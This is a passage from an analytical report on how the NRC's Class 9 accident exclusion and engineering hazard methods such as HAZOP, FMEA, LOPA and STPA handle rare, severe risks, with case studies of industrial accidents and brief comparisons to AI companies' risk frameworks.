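The possibility of Class 9 accidents did influence decisions inside the agency. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, obtained a 1975 memo in which Hanauer discussed Burlington, Edgar and Ravenswood, three proposed sites that the regulators had rejected for being too close to large populations. He thought that the written rules and the design basis accidents alone would have allowed a plant at Burlington and probably at the other two. One official rationale for the rejections was the difficulty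 of evacuation, but he wrote that behind it was a thought "in the backs of everybody's minds" that very large accidents were possible. Keeping reactors away from cities is a countermeasure to a Class 9 accident, so the agency was guarding against a danger that it treated in its public documents as too unlikely to discuss.

The staff also made open exceptions for unusual designs. They discussed Class 9 accidents in the 1977 impact statement for an experimental reactor at Clinch River. They also wanted the impact statement for one company's proposed floating nuclear plants to cover core melts. They thought a melt was about as likely off the coast as on land, but the molten core could fall into the sea. The annex had excluded all Class 9 accidents because of their low probability, but the staff based this exception on consequences. The same argument could apply to an ordinary plant near a city,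 since an accident there would expose more people than an equally likely one in the countryside.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to direct the first detailed estimate of the probabilities and consequences of major reactor accidents. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, took three years, about $4 million and 70 person-years. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that break a system's failure down into the smaller failures that could cause it. They estimated how often pumps, valves and other parts failed, then combined these estimates to find the most likely ways for a core to melt.

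The study estimated that, with 100 plants running, a person's chance of being killed in a reactor accident was one in 5 billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. But most of that small risk came from Class 9 accidents, which the impact statements left out. In a policy statement enclosed with *Request for Transmittal of Statement of Interim Policy* (Denton, 1980), the NRC later explained why it was abandoning the nine classes and wrote that, according to the study, Class 9 accidents "dominate the accident risk".

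Rare accidents can account for most of the total risk because risk depends on consequences as well as probability. If a minor accident happens once in 100 years and does 1 unit of harm, it causes an average of 0.01 units a year. If a meltdown happens once in 100,000 years and does 100,000 units of harm, it causes an average of 1 unit a year, a hundred times as much. A review that left out the meltdown because it is a thousand times rarer would miss 99 per cent of the total risk.

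The exemption could be defended on the grounds that most of a negligible risk is still negligible, but only if the estimate of the total risk was sound. That estimate came from analysing the accidents that the AEC had exempted. A review group appointed by the NRC reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. The NRC accepted these findings in January 1979.

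### The courts uphold the exclusion

Opponents of new plants repeatedly challenged the exclusion in court and lost. The main precedent was the D.C. Circuit's *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. U.S.* (1975), an appeal over two reactors about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. The local group that sued emphasised how severe a Class 9 accident would be. The judges agreed about the consequences but held that an event can be so improbable as to be "almost totally unworthy of consideration". The group had not disputed the AEC's finding of low probability or its method.

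In *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), opponents of a reactor on Hutchinson Island, Florida, argued before the D.C. Circuit that the NRC had to examine the effects of a major accident. The judges replied that the law was "well settled" by the Carolina case and others. They acknowledged that the Reactor Safety Study had since found Class 9 accidents significantly more probable than the 1957 study had indicated, but noted that later decisions had reaffirmed the precedent. The judges thus let stand a finding of low probability that nobody had contested in the Carolina case, despite newer evidence against it.

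In a brief to the NRC about the floating plants dated 12 January 1979, two weeks after the Hodder decision, the Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the exclusion. The Union accepted that agencies may ignore sufficiently improbable events, but objected that the NRC had no technical basis for putting Class 9 among them. It argued that the Reactor Safety Study was the only serious attempt to provide that basis and that the review group had undermined it. It added that the annex was only a proposal with no legal force, and that the Carolina judges had relied on the evidence in that case. It asked the NRC to let people argue about Class 9 accidents plant by plant until the agency had a proper rule.

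### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency cooling started, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it back, and part of the core melted. It was the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, but it did not release large amounts of radiation (Walker, *Three Mile Island*, 2004).

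The accident tested the choices made in the 1960s. The emergency cooling that the AEC had come to rely on was available, but operators reduced its flow. The containment kept most of the radioactive material in, although a General Electric executive had accused the AEC of having an "almost mystical belief" in it. General Electric had, however, correctly warned that the AEC's list of design basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones.

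The accident did not fit the nine classes neatly. The damage to the core went beyond the design basis, but the release was far smaller than those people generally associated with Class 9. In the draft paper, Denton's staff wrote that accidents of this type "must now be considered credible" and discussed enlarging Class 8 to include them, which implies that Class 8 had not previously covered them. The NRC's policy statement cites the accident as a reason for change but assigns it no class.

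The staff considered four ways to deal with the annex.

| Option | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | Almost no extra work | Severe public criticism would continue |
| Enlarge Class 8 and exempt a smaller Class 9 | Some continuity with past practice | Nobody could yet say precisely where the new boundary should lie |
| Drop the classes and estimate accident risks plant by plant | A more objective analysis | More work, and possible doubts about past decisions |
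| Write one general statement for all plants | Greater depth | It would take a few years and many staff |

They recommended the third option. They expected an accident section to grow to 10 or 15 pages, and the first one to take about four person-months and each later one to take one or two. The second option would have corrected the list but kept the exemption, so the next unexpected accident could have fallen into the new Class 9.

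The NRC published its interim policy on 13 June 1980, withdrawing the annex and telling its staff to stop using the classification. Impact statements now had to cover sequences of failures that could melt the core, give roughly equal attention to the probability of a release and the probability of its consequences, and identify the major uncertainties. The name was still in use more than a year later, when Tedesco (1981), in *Class 9 Accident Analyses in the Beaver Valley, Unit 2 Power Station*, asked a Pittsburgh utility for an analysis of "Class 9 accidents".

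The majority of the commissioners expected the new reviews to reach conclusions similar to the old ones, and wrote that the policy was no reason to reopen past cases unless they involved special circumstances. Commissioners Gilinsky and Bradford objected that these statements were "absolutely inconsistent" with an even-handed reappraisal of a position they called erroneous. Their criticism seems justified, since the NRC was announcing the likely result of analyses it had not yet done.

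### How much the accident changed

People had anticipated this danger before it happened. Class 9 had a published definition and a long record of public argument. By the four tests used for the other schemes, it had a place and a name but no action, at least in the environmental reviews, because the AEC gave instructions not to analyse it.

The search for new dangers also suffered. "Class 9" covered many possible accident sequences, and applicants who did not have to discuss the class in their environmental reports did not need to identify those sequences for the reports. Rasmussen's team did have to identify them, and Wellock credits their study with finding key safety weaknesses that led to Three Mile Island, four years before the accident.

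Much of the case for the 1980 policy also predates the accident. The NRC's first reason for withdrawing the annex was that it excluded the accidents that dominate the risk, and the agency could have given that reason in 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency had been asking for better treatment of Class 9 accidents since 1973, and by November 1978 the NRC had a project to revise its accident reviews. The immediate request for a new policy came from the floating plants case, which was already before the NRC when the accident happened.

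But the work under way was slow and focused partly on the wrong accidents. In 1973 the staff first promised to update the annex's assumptions. A few years later they renewed the promise and planned, as part of the preparatory work, to study Classes 3 to 8 more closely, though applicants were already analysing those accidents. The courts were not pressing for more, as Hodder showed three months before the accident. The commissioners' order in the floating plants case, in which they asked how to modify the annex, came six months after the accident.

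Most plausibly, the earlier work supplied the reasons and methods for the NRC's change of policy, while the accident at Three Mile Island made it very hard to keep calling core damage incredible. The NRC might eventually have changed its policy without the accident, but judging by the evidence from the 1970s, it would probably have done so later and less completely.

### Limerick and the options for mitigation

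The 1980 policy required the NRC to analyse severe accidents, but it did not settle whether the agency also had to consider ways to limit the damage. That question reached a federal appeals court in a case about the Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia. The NRC's staff expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of the plant by 2000. They had studied severe accidents at Limerick in detail, but in their impact statement they neither considered nor rejected design changes that could make such an accident less harmful. One such change was a filtered vent, which lets operators release pressure from the containment building through a filter before the pressure breaks it. Filtered vents had gained some acceptance in Europe.

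The NRC had excluded these options in general terms. It started work on a rule about severe accidents in October 1980 but dropped it in its 1985 *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants*. The NRC concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and that hearings about individual plants should not consider further mitigation measures. Commissioner James Asselstine, who dissented when the NRC applied this policy to Limerick, cited the agency's own estimate of a 50-50 chance of another accident at least as severe as Three Mile Island within twenty years.

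A citizens' group sued and won on this point in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*. Judge Becker (1989) wrote for the majority that the NRC had ruled out the options without reaching a conclusion about the cost or effectiveness of any of them. The court held that a policy statement could not replace that analysis, and that the NRC could not treat all plants alike, because the same accident would do more harm near Philadelphia than in a thinly populated area. The agency's lawyers argued that severe accidents were too "remote and speculative" to require consideration, essentially the argument of 1971. Becker replied that the NRC itself had made no such finding in the case, and that its large research programme on severe accidents suggested the opposite.

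The court required the NRC to consider mitigation options but did not require it to install any. The NRC published its evaluation for Limerick in August 1989 and reported no significant new information bearing on the licence. It later reviewed such options at other plants. More than seventeen years had passed between the publication of a class of severe accidents and the legal duty to consider how to mitigate them. The exemption probably contributed to the delay, because a reviewer who doesn't analyse an accident cannot compare the measures that might limit it.

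Limerick Ecology Action lost its challenge over sabotage. The NRC had left sabotage out of the numerical risk assessment because it thought nobody could estimate the probability, and the court's majority accepted this because the group had not proposed a workable method. An expert had counted at least eleven acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981, but the NRC's licensing boards found this insufficient. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989) records that one judge dissented, arguing that the NRC may not ignore a risk simply because it is unquantifiable. Difficulty in quantifying risks also keeps some of them off OpenAI's main list. Sabotage already had a countermeasure, as nuclear weapons do in OpenAI's framework, because the NRC required every plant to have a detailed security plan against it.

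## How HAZOP and FMEA find hazards and record safeguards

Chemical engineers in Britain developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find accidents that nobody had thought of. In a HAZOP workshop, a team goes through the drawings of a plant pipe by pipe. American military engineers had already developed a comparable exercise, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for the parts of a machine.

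HAZOP and FMEA both identify hazards before recording safeguards, but safeguards still influence which hazards the team examines, mainly through rules about which combinations of failures count as credible.

### Why engineers developed the methods

In the early 1960s the British chemical company ICI was building much larger plants than before, and some of them worked badly. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of starting it up. ICI already reviewed its designs, but it concluded that the quality of these reviews depended too heavily on who took part, according to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence.

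ICI tried a more formal approach on the design of a phenol plant. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes a team of three who met three days a week for four months. ICI engineers kept the method inside the company until 1974, the year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers. The first course for outsiders came shortly afterwards and was fully booked. Elhosary (2024) traces the first use of the name "HAZOP" to Trevor Kletz, an ICI engineer, in 1983.

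FMEA is older than HAZOP. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* dates its first formal description to a 1949 US military procedure, and Quality Training Portal's *History of FMEAs* says the military wanted to reduce failures in munitions production. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, notes that accounts of the origin disagree. Some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. A weapon or spacecraft has many parts, and the failure of just one can be enough to lose the whole thing. Engineers used FMEA to find such parts in advance.

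### A HAZOP row with no safeguard

A HAZOP team of people from different disciplines divides the plant into parts, such as a vessel or a length of pipe, and states what the designer intended each part to do. The team then combines a short list of guide words with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature. Primatech, a safety consultancy, gives "no", "more" and "less" as examples, and Crawley's list also has "reverse", "as well as" and "other than".

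In a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, "no flow" means that the water stops, "reverse flow" means that it runs back towards the supply, and "more temperature" means that it arrives too warm to cool the reactor properly. For each deviation that makes sense, the team records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any action needed. An entry might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
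|---|---|
| Part of the plant | Cooling water pipe to the reactor |
| Design intent | Supply enough water to keep the reactor below 180°C |
| Deviation | No flow |
| Causes | Pump stops, valve fails closed, or pipe blocks |
| Consequences | Reactor overheats, a faster reaction begins, and the vessel bursts |
| Safeguards | None |
| Action | Process engineer to propose a backup water supply and an automatic shutdown before the plant starts up |

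Although the safeguards column is empty, the row stays in the worksheet and someone has to act on it. The team didn't need a remedy in mind to write the row, because they found the hazard by applying the guide word "no" to the pipe on the drawing. Guide words are therefore a practical way to produce the independent list of hazards that the AI company in the first worked example needed.

A very similar accident happened at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in December 2007. According to the investigation by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2009), T2 was making its 175th batch of a gasoline additive when the reactor's cooling failed, probably because of a blocked water pipe or a faulty valve. Above 390°F (about 199°C), slightly hotter than the normal process, a second reaction began that produced still more heat. The reactor burst about ten minutes after operators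 reported the problem, and the explosion killed four employees.

Guide words can lead a HAZOP team to a deviation, but the team still has to know what the deviation would do. A team at T2 would easily have reached "no flow", but it is much less certain that it would have recorded "the vessel bursts" as a consequence. The two owners had degrees in chemistry and chemical engineering, yet CSB thought they probably did not know that a runaway reaction was possible. A team with the same knowledge might have recorded only "spoiled batch".

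### FMEA and the risk priority number

An FMEA team works through a product component by component. It records each way the component could fail (the failure mode), the effect on the whole product, the cause, and the current controls, which are what the company already does to prevent or detect the failure. The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence, and detection. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how likely the failure is. A higher detection score means the failure is harder to detect, so a 10 means the company is very unlikely to catch it before the product reaches a customer.

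Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. Here are two invented rows for a car factory.

| | Steering shaft | Air-conditioning hose |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Snaps | Leaks |
| Effect | Driver cannot steer | Cabin gets hot |
| Cause | Hidden flaw in the steel | Loose clamp |
| Current controls | None that would find the flaw | Spot checks |
| Severity | 10 | 6 |
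| Occurrence | 2 | 6 |
| Detection | 10 | 6 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 |

The steering shaft correctly gets the worst possible score for detection because no control detects its failure. Yet this catastrophic failure still ranks second, behind a hot cabin.

The trouble comes from multiplying scores that are only ranks. A severity of 6 does not mean six-tenths as bad as losing the steering, so there is no reason a slightly higher score elsewhere should make up the difference. Very different failures can also get the same product. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual* (2020) compares scores of 10, 8 and 3 with 3, 8 and 10. Both give 240, but the first failure can kill the customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance.

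A cut-off makes this worse, because if the car company acted only on numbers above 210, it would fix the hose but not the shaft. Practitioners knew about the problem. The older approach already required attention for any severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the product of the scores, and a 2009 standard from SAE International, an engineering standards body, also put less emphasis on cut-offs. A team that followed this advice would not have ignored the shaft.

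In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, went further and dropped the risk priority number in their joint handbook. In slides introducing the change, AIAG and VDA (2019) objected that the number "weights each factor equally". They replaced it with tables in which the team looks up its combination of scores to find an action priority of high, medium or low. According to PTC, a software company, severity has the most weight in these tables, followed by occurrence and then detection, so the steering shaft comes ahead of the hose.

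The priority is for action to reduce the risk, which is the next step. In VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), the team gives each action a responsible person and a deadline, and later confirms that the action worked. This step addresses one of the blind spots described at the start, a listed risk with nobody in charge of it.

The tables correct the arithmetic but not the scores that go into them. The occurrence score is a forecast, and the team may have little to base it on for a new kind of component. Because FMEA goes component by component, it also has no row for a danger that arises while every part works as designed. STPA, a newer method, covers such cases.

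### Layer of protection analysis

A HAZOP row shows whether a safeguard exists. To find out whether the safeguards are enough, engineers can run a layer of protection analysis on the more serious rows. They estimate how often the initiating event occurs, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. This is the residual risk formula with frequencies in place of scores.

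Suppose a valve supplying a reactor sticks open once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the pressure rising 10 per cent of the time, and an automatic shutdown fails 1 per cent of the time. The accident frequency is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years. With no layers, the frequency stays at 0.1. If the company has decided to tolerate such an accident once in 10,000 years at most, the unprotected row exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000. That number stands out on the page, and it also tells the designers how much protection they have to add.

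As before, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the alarm and the shutdown both relied on one sensor, and the shutdown failed whenever the alarm did, the frequency would be 0.01 a year, a hundred times higher.

CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) shows how far a list of safeguards can be from the protection people actually have. In 2015 a hazard study at the plant, in Pasadena, Texas, had named three safeguards that should keep the pressure in a reactor under control. If each had failed independently one time in ten, all three would have failed together once in a thousand demands. On 19 May 2018, while staff were starting up the reactor, none of them worked:

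- Operators could open a valve to lower the pressure, but Kuraray restricted its use, and nobody opened it until after the accident.
- An automatic system should have reacted to very high pressure, but staff had disabled it for the start-up.
- A pressure switch could shut off the supply of ethylene. The operator had already shut it off, and the pressure was coming from liquid ethylene warming up inside the reactor.

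The emergency relief system then opened to protect the vessel, but it released more than a tonne of flammable ethylene sideways into an area where contractors were welding. The resulting fire injured 23 workers.

Before a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery in California, the hazard study team had relied on its own judgement of whether safeguards were effective. After the fire, the state began to require certain refineries to carry out a layer of protection analysis or something equally effective. They must use failure rates from their own site or, where those do not exist, from the industry. This is an improvement for pumps and valves, which have long histories, but for a danger with no history, neither the starting frequency nor the failure rates would be available.

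### Which scenarios count as credible

A HAZOP team might never finish if it considered every combination of failures, so most teams assume that only one thing goes wrong at a time. They call two independent failures at once "double jeopardy" and do not analyse them further.

*Przeoczone zagrożenie* ("Overlooked hazard", 2025), an article from UDT, Poland's technical inspection office, examines this rule in detail. One reason it gives for limiting the combinations is that adequate protection against some of them might be impossible to build. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, argues that a plant with enough safeguards against each cause separately very probably has enough against the rare combination, so discussing the combination would mostly waste time.

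A team can leave out a double failure because nobody could guard against it, or because the team assumes that existing safeguards are enough. Both reasons depend on countermeasures, although the method otherwise starts from hazards. In either case, the record has no row for the double failure, so a reader can't check the decision to omit it.

The rule is defensible when used carefully, and UDT gives a numerical example. Two gas sources, at five and six times the pressure a vessel can withstand, feed the vessel through separate pressure-reducing devices. Each device fails about once in ten years. The designer has to decide whether to size the vessel's safety valve for one failed device or both.

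If a first failure could go unnoticed, UDT puts the chance of both at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, which is far too high to ignore. But the vessel has a pressure alarm, and operators can make a failed device safe in four hours, or about 0.00045 of a year. The second device would have to fail within those four hours. Since either device could be the first to go, the frequency is

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.00045 = 0.000009 a year

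or nine in a million. UDT concludes that the designer can then size the valve for a single failure.

This holds only if the failures are independent and people notice the first one quickly. UDT shows that one design choice can remove that independence. If the designer lets a single controller operate both devices, one fault can open both, and the frequency rises from nine in a million to one in ten.

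The second condition depends on a safeguard. The team leaves the double failure out of the study because it assumes the alarm works, but if the alarm has been dead for months, the double failure is roughly a thousand times more likely than the team thought. UDT quotes an American Petroleum Institute standard under which teams should normally treat a hidden failure as an existing condition. A team that followed it would consider the dead alarm instead of dismissing the double failure as "double jeopardy".

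H2Tools, a safety website, describes a safety coordinator who joined a hazard study at a new workplace. The team was discarding many scenarios because several things would have to fail for them to happen, but she thought the study should include them. The team leader told her that the site had worked this way for years and that no auditor or government inspector had objected.

Primatech's *Multiple Failures in PHA*, which draws on an article by the firm's hazard analysis specialist, Paul Baybutt, argues against leaving out combinations of failures. It accepts that measures against single failures also help against double failures, unless both failures have the same cause. For example, buying more reliable level controllers for two columns does not prevent a double failure if an engineer has given both controllers the wrong setting. A double failure may also be much worse than either failure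 alone, so it can need a safeguard that neither would justify on its own.

Process Improvement Institute reports that several aircraft engines used to fail on the same flight more often than they do now, because one mechanic could work on all of them on the same day and repeat a mistake. Regulators responded by staggering the maintenance. The consultancy calls the general claim that double failures are not credible "definitely wrong", though it agrees that truly simultaneous failures are rare and that teams are right to skip them. Double failures are credible partly because of fatigue. During a restart, tired workers might each make errors 20 times as often as usual, which makes a pair of errors 20 × 20 = 400 times as likely.

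UDT also takes from a 2003 book by Nigel Hyatt the point that double failures may each be too rare to bother with but still add up, because there are so many of them. A plant with 200 devices like the two on the vessel would have 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs. At nine in a million a year for each pair, the plant can expect some pair to be out of action together about 0.18 times a year, or once every five or six years. Most pairs would do no harm, so this overstates the danger. But a team that dismissed the pairs one by one would miss the total, much as a reviewer who set aside each Class 9 accident as improbable could miss most of a reactor's risk.

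FMEA has similar built-in limits. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, a military standard revised in 1980, defines the analysis as documenting "all probable failures in a system within specified ground rules". The failures recorded therefore depend on who judges what is probable and who writes the ground rules.

An exception for severe consequences can keep such a rule from hiding the worst cases. UDT notes that a plant's owner may choose to assess a scenario fully if its consequences would be extreme, even when it qualifies as double jeopardy. The old rule about severity scores of 9 and 10 made the same kind of exception in FMEA. But the exception UDT describes is optional, and UDT finds little discussion of such exceptions in the literature.

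### From the record to the action

A row with an empty safeguards column improves safety only if somebody acts on it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allows a company to decline a recommendation from its hazard study if the recommendation is based on factual errors, if it is unnecessary for worker safety, if another measure would protect workers well enough, or if the recommendation is "infeasible".

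That last ground lets a company leave a danger unmitigated if no workable remedy exists. It is much better to consider feasibility at this point than when deciding which dangers to list, because the company has to justify its decision in writing with adequate evidence, and the danger stays in the record. Anyone who later finds a remedy can see where to use it.

Kuraray's 2015 study team warned that ethylene from some of the relief systems could cause a fatal fire or explosion, and recommended a study of the danger to workers. Management rejected the recommendation. Company policy did not require managers to give reasons, and CSB found none on record. CSB thought that if managers had evaluated the recommendation properly, they would probably have found the fault and prevented the accident.

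AIHA (2024), the American industrial hygiene association, describes a refinery with a similar gap. Its hazard studies had identified overflow as a danger, but the refinery had no safeguard to stop liquid naphtha from overflowing from a tower into a vapour line. The overflow happened, and when operators drained the vessel that had filled, the vapour ignited.

The record also has to outlast the people who made it. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) follows one danger over sixteen years at a factory in Louisville, Kentucky, that made caramel colouring:

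| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2008 | A HAZOP, carried out after an earlier fatal explosion, recommended tests of how the ingredients react |
| 2012 | Tests of one product showed a dangerous reaction, and the factory decided to enlarge the emergency relief system on Reactor 3. It later did the same for Reactor 4 |
| 2012 | The form for the Reactor 3 change included an action to update the HAZOP. Nobody filled in the boxes for "Action Taken" and "Date of Completion" |
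| 2021 | The factory installed Reactor 6 without a hazard analysis, because its design copied the older Reactor 2 |
| 2024 | A vent valve on Reactor 6 failed closed, the sugar inside decomposed, and the reactor exploded, killing two employees |

The 2008 HAZOP led to a test of an unknown danger, and the test led to better protection on two reactors, including larger relief systems. But the designers of Reactor 6 did not know about the test results or the larger systems, and they gave it a relief system that would have needed to be four times larger. The CSB attributed this partly to the factory having no one in charge of its safety policies. The factory's rules called for a hazard review every year, but it did not review the hazards of its existing reactors again after 2008.

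### Baybutt's critique and the replies

Everything so far assumes that the team finds the hazard. Baybutt doubted this in a 2015 critique of HAZOP. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarises the argument that the method may be capable of a thorough search in theory but is unlikely to achieve one in practice. The weaknesses include the limits of the guide words, the lack of guidance on finding causes, and difficulties with compound deviations and chemical reactions. The orderly appearance of a HAZOP also creates a "deceptive sense of security", because a team that has filled in every row can easily believe that it has found every hazard.

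The accidents at T2 and Louisville support him on chemical reactions, though the Louisville HAZOP at least led to tests. Crawley, co-author of three editions of a standard guide to HAZOP, describes other failings that fit the critique. In the 1980s many study leaders had only a few days' experience and recited guide words without prompting real discussion. Some teams applied every guide word to every property, even where the combination was meaningless. Mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and Crawley advises stopping the session when it does.

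Crawley recommends better leadership rather than a different method. A good leader replaces "no flow" with a concrete question, such as what would happen if a particular pump stopped, and then asks the team how else the flow could be lost. Crawley also cites successes, such as a 1984 HAZOP for the Clyde oil platform. It found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a tank that separates gas from drilling mud, so the designers made the seal deeper. On the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, gas blew out the seal in the same kind of tank and spread into the drilling area.

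One case chosen by a supporter cannot show how often HAZOP succeeds, and Crawley also reports faults that it missed. In one refrigeration plant, the spring in an oil drain valve was so strong that no oil could get out. The drawing showed the valve but not its type, so the HAZOP team could not have found the fault. Crawley recommends an FMEA for critical equipment of this sort.

Crawley also argues that many hazards come up more than once, under different guide words, so the team has a second chance to notice them. As a rough estimate, a team that misses a hazard 20 per cent of the time will miss it twice only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. This is reassuring for hazards that people overlook because they are tired or distracted, but it does not apply when nobody in the room knows the relevant chemistry, because the team will then miss the hazard the second time for the same reason as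 the first.

Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, accept much of Baybutt's critique. They agree that even after a costly study, a team cannot be sure it has found all the important scenarios, and they note that many accidents have followed scenarios that nobody considered in the analysis. They would keep HAZOP and add other sources of information, especially near misses and upsets in the running plant. Software can also search accident databases for cases that resemble the plant under study.

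Researchers have tried to automate HAZOP since the 1980s. Pasman and Rogers report that one system roughly halved the time needed, but that users of another judged only 10 to 30 per cent of its scenarios correct and useful. Kletz was impressed by some of this work but warned that someone on the team may know of a serious hazard that does not appear on the drawings, which a program working from the drawings would miss.

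Pasman and Rogers also complain that companies use HAZOP results only once. Operators usually know little about the HAZOP of their own plant, and some have no access to it, so they have to learn from mishaps what the team may already have written down. Operators could also add scenarios from their own experience, but Pasman and Rogers question whether this happens in practice.

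## Hazard analysis methods tested against each other and applied to AI

Nobody has a complete list of a plant's hazards, so researchers can't directly check how many a HAZOP team missed. They can instead have two teams study the same system with different methods and compare their lists. If both methods find nearly all the hazards, the lists should largely agree.

### Two workshops at one clinic

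*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two hazard analysis methods at a London service where pharmacists manage patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff used a healthcare version of FMEA. Five others with matching jobs used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the work step by step and asks, for instance, what would happen if nobody obtained the patient list. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

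| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

Even counting partial matches, each group found less than half of what the other found. The FMEA group rated 12 risks as both most serious and worth pursuing. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including the risk of writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all.

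The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed, using a method that zoologists use to estimate animal populations. If a partial match counts as half, the FMEA group found about 37 per cent of the risks on the SWIFT list. If the 72 risks it found were the same share of all risks, the total would be 72 ÷ 0.37, or about 195. Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula and got 190. The two lists together hold roughly 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither.

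This calculation assumes that the groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. Obvious risks are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. But a looser rule for matching risks would lower the estimate.

The method alone can't explain the difference between the lists, since the groups had different members and one had three times as much time. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test by Shebl and others, in which two groups used FMEA on the same process and still had only a few risks in common. Group membership may therefore affect the results as much as the method does.

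Earlier incident investigations and staff interviews had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients passed between the service and others, such as their family doctors. Both groups' lists also largely omitted these risks, because the task diagram covered only work under the service's direct control. Google DeepMind set structural risks aside for a similar reason, but it did so openly, whereas here the diagram excluded risks before anyone had discussed them.

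Potts and colleagues recommend that teams write down issues that seem out of scope and regularly review whether to widen the analysis. The list would be a residual category, and the regular review would make it better than most such categories.

### How STPA works

FMEA starts with parts that fail, and HAZOP with departures from the design. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004, starts with the harm and looks for ways that control over the system could fail to prevent it. The automatic doors of a train are a simple example.

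First, the team lists the losses it wants to avoid, such as a passenger's death. It then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the doors are open while the train is moving, and another is that passengers cannot get out of a burning train. Negating a hazard gives a safety requirement, such as "the doors must not be open while the train is moving", which the team can write down before anyone knows how to meet it.

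Second, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. A computer signals a motor to open or close the doors. The computer gets data from sensors on the positions of the doors and the train, and on whether there is an emergency. The diagram can also include the driver and the managers who set the driver's rules.

Third, the team takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to open the doors, the results might be:

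| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The computer doesn't give it | There is a fire and the doors stay shut |
| The computer gives it when it shouldn't | The doors open between stations at full speed |
| The timing or order is wrong | The doors open several minutes after the fire alarm |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The doors stop halfway and a wheelchair can't get through |

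Fourth, the team looks for causes. The doors might stay shut in a fire because a sensor has broken, a cause that an FMEA should also find. But they might also stay shut because the designers programmed the computer to open them only at a platform. If the train stops in a tunnel, the passengers are trapped even though every part is working as designed.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that in the third step analysts do not ask whether a mitigation is in place. They therefore list an unsafe command whether or not it has a safeguard. STPA still depends on control, because the four questions apply only to commands in the diagram. If nobody has the power to intervene, there is no command to ask about, and the team has to notice this for itself. That could be a serious weakness for a risk like gradual disempowerment, where the problem may be that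 no one is in charge.

### STPA compared with FMEA

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. The FMEA list had 21 hazards and the STPA list had 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards each covered two FMEA hazards.

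FMEA missed 11 of the 30 different hazards, and STPA missed eight. For example, FMEA missed that a false signal might make the car brake unnecessarily, and STPA missed that an attacker might impersonate one of the measuring devices.

Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods give similar results because both found much the same kinds of hazard, though STPA described the causes in more detail. Neither method found a hazard caused by human error. They attribute this to the system involving little human input, but the system gives the driver a chance to react before it brakes, so a driver who has learned from false alarms to ignore the warning seems an obvious example of such a hazard. One person did the FMEA and another did the STPA, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst.

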